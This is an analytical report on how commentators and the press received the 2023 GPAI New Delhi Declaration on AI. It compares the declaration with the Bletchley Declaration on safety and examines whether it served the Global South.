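# Reception and criticism of the 2023 GPAI New Delhi Declaration

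## What was adopted in New Delhi, and who commented on it?

Ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) adopted the GPAI New Delhi Declaration in the Indian capital on 13 December 2023. The fourteen-paragraph statement on AI is not legally binding. In it, the ministers renewed their support for existing principles on trustworthy AI, backed an Indian plan for sharing computing power and data, and made agriculture a priority of GPAI's work. Indian news outlets covered the adoption within a day, but little analysis followed. Much of what now circulates about a "New Delhi Declaration" on AI concerns a later text from a different body.

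Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy economies, has housed GPAI's secretariat from the start. GPAI has no regulatory powers. By December 2023 it had 29 members, counting the EU as one. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes its structure at the time. A Council of ministers made the final decisions, and a steering committee of government and outside representatives drew up work plans. Between 100 and 150 experts from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society ran applied projects and wrote reports and recommendations from the results. They worked unpaid for six to eight hours a month in four groups (responsible AI, data governance, the future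 of work, and innovation and commercialisation), supported by centres in Montreal and Paris.

The presidency, or lead chair, changes each year. Japan held it in 2023. India, a founding member, was the incoming support chair and was due to become lead chair for 2024, according to an announcement published on the prime minister's website before the 12–14 December summit (PM India, 2023). India therefore hosted the meeting and briefed the press on it while Japan still presided.

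### The fourteen paragraphs

A good part of GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) is routine. The ministers thank Japan (paragraph 4), applaud the experts (5), commend the organisers (10) and promise to make GPAI's output more visible (11). The other paragraphs contain the declaration's substantive content.

In paragraph 2 the ministers restate their commitment to the OECD Recommendation on AI, a set of principles from 2019, and tie it to democratic values, human rights, privacy, security, intellectual property and innovation. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. GPAI's terms of reference already referred to the Recommendation, so the paragraph adds no obligation.

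Paragraph 3 comes closest to a promise on regulation. The ministers affirm that they will continue to work "within our respective jurisdictions" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, through regulations, policies, standards and other initiatives "as appropriate". Each government decides what is appropriate, and one that was already acting could meet the commitment by continuing its existing work.

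In paragraph 6, the ministers recognise how fast advanced AI systems are improving and expect them to bring growth, innovation and jobs. The harms they name are misinformation and disinformation, job losses, opaque or unfair systems, weak safeguards for personal data and intellectual property, and dangers to democratic values and human rights. They mention generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) once, as an issue for GPAI's applied projects to address. In the same paragraph, they say societies need equitable access to resources to "build competitive AI solutions".

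Paragraph 7 is the most distinctively Indian part of the declaration. In it, the ministers support India's intention to promote "collaborative AI", a plan under which GPAI members back projects that widen access to computing, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. The collaboration is limited to work "among GPAI Members", and any sharing must comply with intellectual property and data protection law. The ministers endorse only the intention, without specifying which projects they will support or who will pay for the computing resources.

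In paragraph 8, the ministers support the joint development of skills, infrastructure, risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms, "including among low and middle-income countries". Paragraph 9 makes sustainable agriculture a new thematic priority for GPAI. Agriculture is the only economic sector with its own paragraph, which covers issues ranging from soil quality and drought to the position of workers in the supply chain.

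The remaining three paragraphs concern GPAI's place among other organisations. In paragraph 12 the ministers acknowledge GPAI's contribution to three statements from 2023: the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks from November's summit in Britain, and the G20 declaration from September's summit in New Delhi. Paragraph 13 commits them to strengthening GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and to making it a "nodal initiative", a hub for cooperation on AI innovation and governance. In paragraph 14 they reaffirm that they want a more diverse membership, with a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries. None of the fourteen paragraphs contains a budget or a deadline.

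### Several texts with one name

Reactions to the 2023 declaration are hard to search for because three statements on AI share the name "New Delhi Declaration", and the 2023 one is the least discussed on the open web.

| Text | Date | Adopted by | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 declaration | 13 December 2023 | GPAI ministers | 29 members (28 countries and the EU) |
| July 2024 declaration | 3–4 July 2024 | GPAI ministers | No number in the text |
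| 2026 summit declaration | February 2026 | Participants in the India AI Impact Summit | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February 2026 |

The first two declarations are both from GPAI. In the July 2024 declaration, GPAI ministers recall the 2023 text in the sixth point, before announcing an integrated partnership with the OECD (GPAI, 2024). The third declaration came from the series of global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. The OECD's official list, *GPAI Declarations*, includes the first two but not the third. China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the third, and none of them belongs to GPAI.

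The number of endorsers reported for the 2026 declaration depends on the date. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The Indian embassy in Belgrade posted a copy of the AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) with 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so the copy probably dates from between those two days. A figure of 88, 89 or 91 in an article about "the New Delhi Declaration" suggests that the writer does not mean the GPAI text.

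The confusion matters because the 2026 text drew criticism that a careless reader could attribute to the 2023 declaration. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, found the operational details thin and wrote in *Fortune* that the declaration sidestepped the concentration of computing power and know-how in a handful of economies and companies. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* faults the same declaration for falling short on human rights. That objection would be plainly wrong if applied to the 2023 declaration, which uses the phrase "human rights" in paragraphs 2 and 6, while the 2026 text never uses it. Think-tank work also tends to focus on the later event. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), at the research centre Carnegie India, took stock of the AI summit process that started at Bletchley,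 which is separate from GPAI. *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, shortens the name further, to "the Delhi Declaration".

Two more texts add to the confusion over the name. The G20 declaration of September 2023 is also named after New Delhi and has a passage on AI. In September 2026 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, adopted their own New Delhi Declaration, in which they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). The Hindustan Times mentioned AI in its headline about the BRICS declaration, *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026). GPAI's own Council also met in New Delhi, on the margins of the February 2026 summit.

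### The minister's briefing

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and information technology, gave the first account of the 2023 declaration when he briefed reporters on the day it was adopted. Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) reproduces the report from the Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency. Chandrasekhar said all 29 members had agreed to the declaration after a ministerial meeting of four and a half hours. The declaration promised to put GPAI "at the front and centre" of shaping AI, and members would work together on applications "in healthcare, agriculture and many other areas".

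The declaration mentions agriculture but not healthcare or anything else related to medicine. PTI also reported in its opening sentence that members committed to "drive a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI", which goes well beyond what the ministers wrote. They promised national action in paragraph 3, supported the development of "governance mechanisms" in paragraph 8, and gave GPAI a key role in global cooperation on governance in paragraph 13. The text does not refer to any single worldwide framework. It also does not use the phrase "Global South", but this is mostly a difference in wording, since "low and middle-income countries" covers many of the same countries.

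Chandrasekhar may have been describing the meeting as well as the document, since ministers who talked for over four hours about uses of AI could easily have discussed hospitals. But few readers could check the briefing against the text. Jain (2023), in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, reported in the *Deccan Herald* on the afternoon of 14 December that the declaration was not yet public and that the newspaper could not get hold of it. Jain also reported that a task force would draw up principles and guardrails for regulating AI over the following months, and that a mid-term GPAI meeting might then discuss them. The declaration contains neither plan, so the 29 members had not agreed to either in that document.

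Later coverage treated the briefing as though it were the declaration itself. CyberPeace's *Unanimous Adoption of New Delhi Declaration on AI*, a post by an Indian non-profit that works on online safety, describes the signatories as committed to joint applications for medical treatment and a worldwide structure for AI safety and trust. Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) carried a longer version of the PTI story that same evening. The story also ran as Outlook India's *Member Nations Unanimously Adopt New Delhi Declaration in Global Partnership on AI* (2023), which called the declaration "a significant step forward in international collaboration". This praise came from a news agency relying on a minister's briefing, so it carries little weight as an independent assessment.

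### The Gateway House article

The most substantial early comment by a foreign-policy specialist is Gateway House's *New Delhi’s quest for AI collaboration* (2023), by Rajiv Bhatia, a former Indian ambassador and a fellow at that think tank. The broadcaster WION first published the article, which is dated 21 December. Bhatia called the GPAI summit "a major step" towards international cooperation and dialogue on AI governance. He was less able to assess the declaration because, according to the article, its text "has not been placed in the public domain".

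By 21 December this was no longer true. The official copy held by the OECD is dated 14 December on its cover, though that may not be when it became public. India TV's *GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), an explainer from the same day, already goes through the concerns of paragraph 6 almost item by item and then the national commitments of paragraph 3, so someone had the text or a close summary of it. On 19 December Suchith Anand, an adviser on data and AI ethics, circulated a link to the full document on GPAI's website, in a message preserved in Research Data Alliance's *Building upon the Global Partnership on AI Ministerial Declaration New Delhi 2023*. Bhatia probably wrote the piece several days before its stated date, since its last sentence places the summit "this week".

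Gateway House's article has other weaknesses as a guide to the declaration. Bhatia repeats the healthcare claim, attributing it to Chandrasekhar. The introduction calls the summit "inaugural", although PMF IAS's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists earlier ones in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, and Bhatia mentions the Japanese one a few lines later. But some of the wording on jurisdictions, regulations and standards closely follows paragraph 3, so Bhatia evidently had a summary. The article's one direct assessment of the declaration, that it sought "a balance between innovation and the risks" of AI, comes from an unnamed expert. Vajiram & Ravi's *The GPAI New Delhi declaration attempts to find a balance*, a set of notes for candidates in India's civil service examinations, uses nearly the same words in its title.

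### Who else wrote about it

Examination notes like these, which condense newspaper articles for students, are the most common form of commentary on the 2023 declaration. Shankar IAS Parliament's *Global Partnership on AI Summit (GPAI)* lists an *Indian Express* explainer, a government press release and GPAI's own material as its sources, and it repeats the judgement about balance. Several pages that agree on this point may therefore be repeating one journalist's reading, and should not count as separate opinions.

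Think-tank writing is scarcer and not always more reliable. *GPAI New Delhi AI Declaration*, an article by Kaushiki K. Singh for the Indian institute IMPRI, gives a mostly fair summary and cites the declaration among its references. But Singh says the ministers emphasised the UN Sustainable Development Goals and endorsed a global repository of digital public infrastructure, and neither is in the declaration. Singh's own arguments are about deepfakes, jobs and gaps in Indian law. Anand's messages for the Research Data Alliance, which promotes the sharing of research data, are a rare case of an individual taking a position. Anand thanked India for bringing countries of the Global South into the conversation and urged it to use its year as lead chair to set a global approach to governing AI.

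None of these writers argues at any length that the ministers chose the wrong priorities or promised too little. The one shortcoming Jain and Bhatia recorded was that they could not read the text. Searches by name found no response to the 2023 declaration from the Internet Freedom Foundation and Access Now, which campaign on digital rights, from the technology-policy site MediaNama, or from the Observer Research Foundation, a large Delhi think tank. Each name was searched only once, so a response may have been missed. The searches did not cover IT for Change, an Indian group that works on technology and development, or the international press.

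## Did it give less weight to safety than the Bletchley Declaration?

The verdict of "balance" in the examination notes came from a comparison with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU had agreed at the British government's AI Safety Summit six weeks before the New Delhi declaration. The *Indian Express* made the comparison in a December 2023 explainer, *Innovation or safety?*, whose headline credited the New Delhi ministers with finding a "middle path". According to the summary that Vajiram & Ravi posted on 16 December, governments at Bletchley had committed to tackling the risks of AI first, while the ministers in New Delhi treated AI as "inherently good" and a catalyst for growth, with some harms to mitigate.

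Two more sets of notes for the same examinations, StudyIQ's *Innovation Or Safety* and IAS Score's *Striking a Balance* (2023), have the same date and draw the same contrast. Both also repeat the point about AI's inherent goodness, a phrase that does not appear in the declaration, so all three sets of notes very probably summarise the same explainer. Vajiram & Ravi and StudyIQ also repeat the mistaken claim about healthcare, and Vajiram & Ravi's definition of frontier AI differs from the one governments adopted at Bletchley.

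*AI Safety* (2024), an academic paper wary of the sudden official enthusiasm for AI safety, takes a similar but more critical view. It describes the GPAI text as more "pro-innovation" than the Bletchley one and says the language of balance implies that "some compromises on safety may be necessary". It also notes that "safe" is the first adjective the ministers use for the AI they want. This is true of paragraph 3, but they had already asked for "trustworthy" AI in paragraph 2.

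### The wording side by side

The words "safe" and "safety" occur fifteen times in the body of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, and twice in the New Delhi Declaration. The Bletchley text is longer, but far less than seven times as long, so length alone does not explain the difference.

| | Bletchley Declaration | 2023 declaration |
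|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Deliberate misuse, loss of control, "catastrophic" harm, disinformation, bias, loss of privacy | Misinformation and disinformation, unemployment, opacity, unfairness, weak protection of intellectual property and personal data, threats to human rights and democratic values |
| Systems covered | Frontier AI above all, some dangerous narrow systems, and AI already in daily use | "Advanced AI systems" and generative AI, both undefined |
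| Action promised | Shared study of the risks, risk-based national policies, safety testing by developers | National rules and standards "as appropriate", applied projects, joint work on risk management frameworks |
| Next steps | A research network on frontier safety and another meeting in 2024 | India's resource-sharing plan for 2024 and a wider GPAI membership |

The New Delhi Declaration gives less weight to extreme risks than the Bletchley Declaration does. The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, admits that their capabilities are "not fully understood", and identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention frontier models, catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. It acknowledges risks from AI in general, and paragraph 8 mentions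 "robust protection of rights, safety, and security", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything.

The New Delhi Declaration's list of harms is shorter, but it includes unemployment, intellectual property and threats to democratic values, none of which appears as a risk in the Bletchley Declaration. The difference over democratic values may be partly due to China, which took part at Bletchley but does not belong to GPAI.

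A more practical difference is that the Bletchley Declaration asks something of AI companies, while the New Delhi Declaration does not. The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous capabilities. This is only encouragement, but it gives outsiders a standard by which to judge companies.

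The contrast between a cautious Bletchley Declaration and an optimistic New Delhi Declaration is much weaker on regulation. The Bletchley Declaration says countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". The New Delhi Declaration, describing the purpose of GPAI's projects, refers to "maximising the benefits and mitigating associated risks". Mitigating a risk is, if anything, a stronger aim than taking it into account. The Bletchley Declaration also opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and qualifies its commitments with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The explainer's claim that it put risk first is overstated, at least for AI in general.

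Paragraph 12 of the 2023 declaration is weaker evidence of agreement with the Bletchley Declaration than it looks. The GPAI ministers credited GPAI with contributing to the Bletchley Declaration and treated it as one of several moves towards inclusive cooperation on "trustworthy AI that supports the good of all", but they did not endorse its content. Their phrasing closely follows a Bletchley sentence about AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", that "is safe, and supports the good of all". The New Delhi version omits the requirement of safety, but this is weak evidence because it could easily be an accident of shortening, since "safe" appears in paragraph 3.

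Of the 29 GPAI members named in the press agency report carried by Rediff, eighteen, counting the EU, had also been at Bletchley, including India, Britain and the United States. These governments had signed a warning of catastrophic harm in November, so leaving it out in December can hardly mean that they had stopped believing it. Jonathan Camrose, Britain's minister for AI, was in New Delhi for the adoption and gave no sign of seeing a retreat. In Lokmat Times' *AI has many use cases but safety is key* (2023), Camrose called GPAI "a really important part" of making AI safe for everybody, while suggesting that the way it works might need a little adjustment.

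### Three explanations

India may have wanted a more optimistic text. DT Next's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework* quotes Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister who later briefed the press on the declaration, warning at Bletchley against demonising technology so far that governments "regulate it out of existence". He added that this would "certainly be a theme" at the GPAI summit. Das (2023) reported in *Mint*, under the title *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*, that the GPAI meeting would build on points about global regulation that Chandrasekhar had put to the Bletchley participants. He returned to the subject at a conference in Bengaluru and described the new focus on safety as an overcorrection, according to Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar, MoS IT, cautions against creating a narrative that demonises AI*.

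That is good evidence of intent, but the Indian government's public statements were not consistent. Chandrasekhar also told reporters in November that innovation "must not get ahead of regulation" and that a global framework on AI risks would be in place by the next safety summit, in South Korea. The prime minister, Narendra Modi, went further when he opened the GPAI summit on 12 December. He warned that AI could play "the greatest role in destroying the 21st century" and that AI-equipped weapons could reach terrorists (PMINDIA, *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023*, 2023). Modi called for a global framework with protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools". He also asked how much testing a tool should undergo before release, and whether auditors could grade tools red, yellow or green by capability.

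The declaration that ministers adopted the next day included none of this. India was probably not trying to keep frontier risk off the agenda, since its own prime minister had raised it. Ministers may have settled most of the text before Modi spoke, as is common with summit declarations. In that case, the speech is evidence of what India was willing to discuss, but says little about what it asked for in the negotiations.

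The second explanation is that the two meetings had different purposes. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the summit's scope published before Bletchley, limits the main focus to misuse of AI, such as for a cyber or biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to be aligned with human values and intentions. It lists misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as wider risks, and leaves them to domestic policy and "existing international processes". It includes GPAI among the bodies already working on these wider risks.

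Misinformation, lack of fairness and unemployment, which paragraph 6 of the New Delhi Declaration lists, closely match the three risks that Britain had set aside. Michael Frank confirms in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, that British officials justified the summit's narrow scope by pointing to other forums, including GPAI. Britain had therefore in effect assigned GPAI much of the list that GPAI's ministers later drew up.

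The division between the forums was a habit or a preference, though, and GPAI's remit did not stop it from addressing the risks of advanced AI. According to GPAI's *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (2025), its 2024 work plan included a project on the safety of generative AI, half of which was called "Mapping AGI Safety Solutions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and worries about losing control of AI centre on such systems. GPAI ministers also named safety and security risks from advanced AI in their July 2024 declaration.

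A third explanation is that richer and poorer states have different interests. Mohanty (2024) put this most clearly in *Why We Need a Global AI Compact*, an essay for Carnegie India. Developing countries, Mohanty wrote, were "intent on maximizing the AI opportunity", while many developed ones concentrated on managing risk. Delegates from the Global South feared that scarce computing power, export controls and licensing requirements would hold back their countries' development. Mohanty was reporting on talks at Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit, held the week before the GPAI meeting, and the essay does not assess the 2023 declaration. It also does not dismiss extreme risk. It argues for a global agreement on AI partly because countries need a shared understanding of "both near-term and long-term risks to humanity".

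Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, did connect this divide to the declaration. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) wrote that ministers had highlighted issues critical to the Global South, and cited their lines on equitable access to resources and on skills and infrastructure. Chaudhuri added that people involved in the negotiations had made clear that access to computing mattered at least as much as safety and risk, which they saw as the main focus of Britain and the United States. This is the closest thing to testimony from the negotiations, but it is second-hand, and Chaudhuri names neither the people nor the countries they represented.

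The countries involved in each declaration are evidence against a simple split between rich and poor. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines all attended Bletchley, but none belonged to GPAI, whose only African member was Senegal. If poorer countries generally resisted talk of catastrophe, the Bletchley text should have been the milder of the two. In that text, governments both warned of catastrophe and supported helping developing countries build AI capacity.

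Each account explains a different part of the text. The interests that Chaudhuri describes help to explain why the ministers wrote so much about access to computing and data, but the ministers could have asked for computing power and still mentioned biological attacks. That omission fits better with the British division of tasks. India's wish not to frighten people about AI probably affected the tone, but the evidence does not show that it had any further effect.

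### Was the omission a fault?

Whether the 2023 declaration is weak on safety depends partly on how safety is defined. The UK government acknowledged in its guide that AI safety has no agreed definition, and suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", including psychological and economic harms. By that definition, ministers' concerns about jobs, privacy and unfair systems were safety concerns.

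Many critics of the Bletchley summit would have preferred the New Delhi Declaration's list of concerns. CSIS reports that civil rights and labour groups feared governments were abandoning people already harmed by AI, and that some saw the summit's narrow scope as a corporate takeover of AI safety. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made the best-known version of this complaint in a speech on the summit's first day, when she asked whether it is not "existential for him" when an elderly patient loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

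Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a case for separate forums that does not depend on ranking the harms in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for RUSI, a London security think tank. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Bletchley "complemented" the work of GPAI, the UN and others on wider social questions and on sharing the benefits of AI. Putting extreme risks and social harms on one summit's agenda, Ó hÉigeartaigh warned, would confuse both, set their supporters against each other and produce watered-down results. Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that extreme risks need close work with technical and security specialists. The commentary concerns later summits and does not discuss the 2023 declaration, but the reasoning applies to it well. The declaration had fourteen paragraphs and also had to cover farming, membership and GPAI's own future, so it would have had little useful to add on biological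 weapons.

No named critic appears to have faulted the 2023 declaration for leaving out catastrophic risk, but the Bletchley text supports a serious case for that criticism. The governments at Bletchley resolved to "broaden" their cooperation on frontier risks to more countries and to work through "existing international fora" as well as future safety summits. GPAI was such a forum, and eighteen of its members had just made that promise. In paragraph 13 of the New Delhi declaration, the ministers also said they wanted GPAI to be a hub for cooperation on AI governance. A body with that ambition cannot easily leave the gravest risk to another meeting, even if the same paragraph urges it to avoid duplicating others' work.

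Later events strengthened the objection. Leaving safety to the summit series works only if the summits keep addressing it, and they soon gave it less attention. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that at the 2025 Paris summit, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". After the India AI Impact Summit a year later, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described a shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development.

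The ministers in New Delhi could not have foreseen this. South Korea and France had already agreed to host further safety summits, so it was reasonable in December 2023 to leave the detail of frontier risk to those meetings. The lack of even one sentence on the subject is harder to defend. Argentina, Mexico, New Zealand, Senegal and Serbia belonged to GPAI but had not been represented at Bletchley, either directly or through the EU. A line repeating the November warning would have added all five to the countries endorsing it, while committing the governments that had already agreed to it to almost nothing new.

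## Did it serve the Global South?

India's government presented the GPAI summit as a gain for the Global South before there was a declaration. In an article inviting readers to the event, Modi wrote that India was committed to "ensuring that nations of the Global South are not the last" to benefit from AI. Business Standard's *With AI, India looks to take giant leap to empower citizens* (2023) reported the pledge, and NRI Focus' *Indian technology and AI has solutions for the Global South* (2023) reprinted the article in full. Modi explained the commitment in his opening speech, published by PMINDIA, saying that unequal access to technology had made societies more unequal in the last century. He added that the Global South would accept AI once it realised it had a crucial part in developing the technology.

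According to the agency report on Rediff, Chandrasekhar then told journalists that the declaration sought to make AI's benefits available to all countries, including those of the Global South, and that GPAI would concentrate on bringing such countries in. The declaration supports the claim about membership much better than the claim about benefits.

The government's summary of the summit, reposted by India Education Diary as *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), lists ten major outcomes, none of which mentions the Global South or developing countries. The item on the declaration lists support for GPAI's projects and consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

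### What the ministers promised poorer countries

Instead of "Global South", the ministers wrote "low and middle-income countries" in GPAI's official text, once in paragraph 8 and once in paragraph 14.

Paragraph 7, on collaborative AI, does not mention poorer countries. Strictly, the words "among GPAI Members" limit the partnership and not the access to computing and data, so a project could in principle serve a non-member country, though the paragraph does not require any project to do so. The only people the ministers single out are "under-represented groups and communities facing vulnerabilities", who live in both rich and poor countries.

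*World Bank Group country classifications by income level for FY24*, reprinted by the British qualifications body OTHM, lists 134 low- and middle-income economies for July 2023 to June 2024. Seven of them belonged to GPAI. If members shared resources only with one another, collaborative AI would leave out the other 127.

In paragraph 8, which is wider, the ministers support building skills, infrastructure and governance, including in low- and middle-income countries, without requiring those countries to belong to GPAI. This is the closest the declaration comes to Chandrasekhar's first claim. But the ministers do not say who will do this work, and "infrastructure" is the only word in the paragraph that could cover computing power. Datasets, algorithms and testbeds appear only in paragraph 7, so the declaration is more specific about resources for members than for poorer countries.

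The pledge in paragraph 14 to seek members from low- and middle-income countries is clearer. Singh reports it correctly in a summary for IMPRI, though the summary is wrong on some other points. The ministers "reaffirm" their commitment, so the aim was not new, and they repeated it in nearly the same words in the July 2024 declaration.

One could also argue that paragraph 9 does more for developing countries than any of these, since drought, flooding and poor soil do the most damage where many people live by farming. The ministers do not make this argument, and they name no country or income group in the paragraph.

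### Carnegie India's view

The fullest favourable reading is in *India's AI Strategy* by Mohanty and Sahu (2024), an essay that Carnegie India published on 22 February. It came out of discussions at the Global Technology Summit, which the think tank hosts jointly with India's foreign ministry. The essay is about India's national strategy and has only one sentence on the GPAI declaration.

Mohanty and Sahu think that India's approach, which favours innovation and uses AI for public welfare, "holds immense value" for developing countries. They give disease detection, farm productivity and translation between languages as examples. They write that India had carried this message abroad "emphatically", first in the G20 declaration of September 2023 and then at the GPAI summit, where "member states agreed to promote equitable access to AI resources for the developing world".

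That sentence overstates the declaration. The members supported India's intention to promote access but did not agree to promote it themselves, and nothing in paragraph 7 corresponds to "for the developing world". Mohanty and Sahu may have read paragraphs 7 and 8 together, or relied on what Indian officials said at the time. Either would be understandable, but a reader who knew only their essay would think that 29 governments had made a commitment to poor countries.

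Their own use of the idea is more modest. India lacks structured data in its local languages, which makes AI systems biased or unrepresentative. They suggest that India should share data with other countries, "in the spirit of 'collaborative AI'", so that the large models that others build on represent Indian culture. The summit session on collaborative AI had a similar emphasis. According to the government, the panel discussed speech recognition for Indian languages and praised Bhashini, India's language platform. India is a developing country of over a billion people, so this would still benefit the Global South, but it shows little about what Senegal would gain.

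Mohanty and Sahu are cautious even about India's prospects for computing power. They point to the price of advanced chips, a shortage of skilled workers and a market that a few suppliers dominate, and recommend that the government start by measuring how much capacity the country has and needs. They also report a debate over whether small open-source models built for particular uses could meet India's needs, or whether India would depend on large proprietary models, mostly foreign. Participants largely expected both to have a place. Small models matter for other developing countries too, since such models would need less of the computing power that paragraph 7 is meant to spread.

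In their essay, Mohanty and Sahu are most critical of AI regulation within India. India had signed the Bletchley Declaration and endorsed principles of fairness, privacy and accountability, but they found no "coherent strategy to regulate AI". They give the example of deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, to which the government had responded with ad hoc advisories and legal threats while the problem continued. They wanted technical guidance on applying the responsible AI principles India had published in 2021, a classification of AI systems by risk, and clear rules on who is liable for harm.

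Mohanty and Sahu nevertheless expected India's "light-touch approach" to appeal to countries of the Global South, which they believed did not want rich countries' "obsession" with existential risk to slow their own development. These views are consistent, because light rules can still be coherent. The prediction is plausible, but it was made in Delhi, and they cite no government outside India that had said it wanted such an approach. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had just signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI, although a country can sign such a warning and still dislike strict regulation.

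Two weeks before the summit, a second Carnegie India article, *AI for All, Beyond the Global North* (Sharma and Ramann, 2023), had raised doubts about India's fitness for the role. Sharma and Ramann thought India could offer developing countries an alternative to the American, European and Chinese approaches. Developing countries lacked computing infrastructure, and the data behind most models came from the Global North. But India had "yet to take a stance on AI governance", and it had less AI infrastructure capacity than the jurisdictions already setting norms. Sharma and Ramann advised India to define its own approach before helping to write common rules, and to use its GPAI chairmanship to press for AI systems that served the Global South.

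Mohanty and Sahu's complaint about regulation, made three months later, suggests that India had not settled its domestic policy by the time ministers met. The declaration did not require it to, because each government kept its own approach under paragraph 3. India could still preside over the partnership, though it had less to offer as a model.

### Who was in the room?

Sharma and Ramann also noted that India was one of "merely four Global South nations" among GPAI's 29 members, but they did not name the four. GPAI's *Community* lists the full membership, which can be compared with the UK government's list of countries at Bletchley, using the World Bank country classifications in force at the time of both meetings.

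| World Bank class, 2023–24 | GPAI, December 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 21: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, UK, US | 18: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, UAE, UK, US |
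| Upper-middle income | 5: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Serbia, Türkiye | 4: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Türkiye |
| Lower-middle income | 2: India, Senegal | 5: India, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Ukraine |
| Low income | None | 1: Rwanda |
| All low and middle income | 7 of 28 countries | 10 of 28 countries |
| African | 1: Senegal | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

The EU is the twenty-ninth participant in both. Indonesia had just moved up from the lower-middle-income group, according to a World Bank note on that year's changes, but this does not affect the totals.

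More Global South countries attended Bletchley than the GPAI meeting by all of these measures. The gap is widest among poorer countries, with six from the bottom two income classes at Bletchley and two at GPAI. Income is an imperfect measure, since Serbia and Ukraine are poor by European standards but not part of the Global South. Excluding those two and Türkiye leaves eight countries for Bletchley and five for GPAI: Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and Senegal, one more than Sharma and Ramann counted. Weighting countries by population would still leave GPAI behind, because India attended both meetings and China attended only Bletchley.

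Attending a summit is not the same as having influence, however. Britain invited the Bletchley guests to a single event, whereas GPAI's members have a lasting seat and India has the chair. The New Delhi text is also slightly firmer about developing countries, although fewer of them were at that summit. At Bletchley, governments merely "welcome" policies that "could help developing countries" build capacity. In New Delhi, ministers supported the development of that capacity and promised to look for poorer members.

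### A club with shared values

GPAI does not admit every country that wants to join. OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* describes it as an initiative based on "shared democratic values" that grew from an idea within the G7, the group of large rich democracies. In paragraph 14 the ministers ask for a broad range of national and regional views "based on our shared values", so they want new perspectives from countries that already agree with them on fundamentals. The Indian briefing likewise limited GPAI's planned expansion to other "like-minded" countries.

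China is not a member of GPAI. The agency report on Rediff, The Hindu and Singh all mention this without objecting. But it is reasonable to object that GPAI speaks about the needs of developing countries while admitting only those that accept principles drafted mainly by rich ones, so it represents at most part of the South. China's absence makes this worse because it leaves out a large potential supplier of computing and software, as well as one of the three approaches to AI governance that Sharma and Ramann thought other countries were choosing between. Sharma and Ramann pointed out that the UN is the forum with "universal representation".

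The criticism about China is the weaker one. Many people would not count China as a spokesman for the Global South, and a body could represent developing countries well without it. Nor have democratic values kept all developing countries out, since Brazil, India and Senegal are members. The criticism about the small number of members is harder to answer. One of GPAI's own expert groups, whose members came from 17 countries, none of them African, saw the problem soon after the partnership began. Its *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* called for more countries to take part, "especially countries and entities from the Global South".

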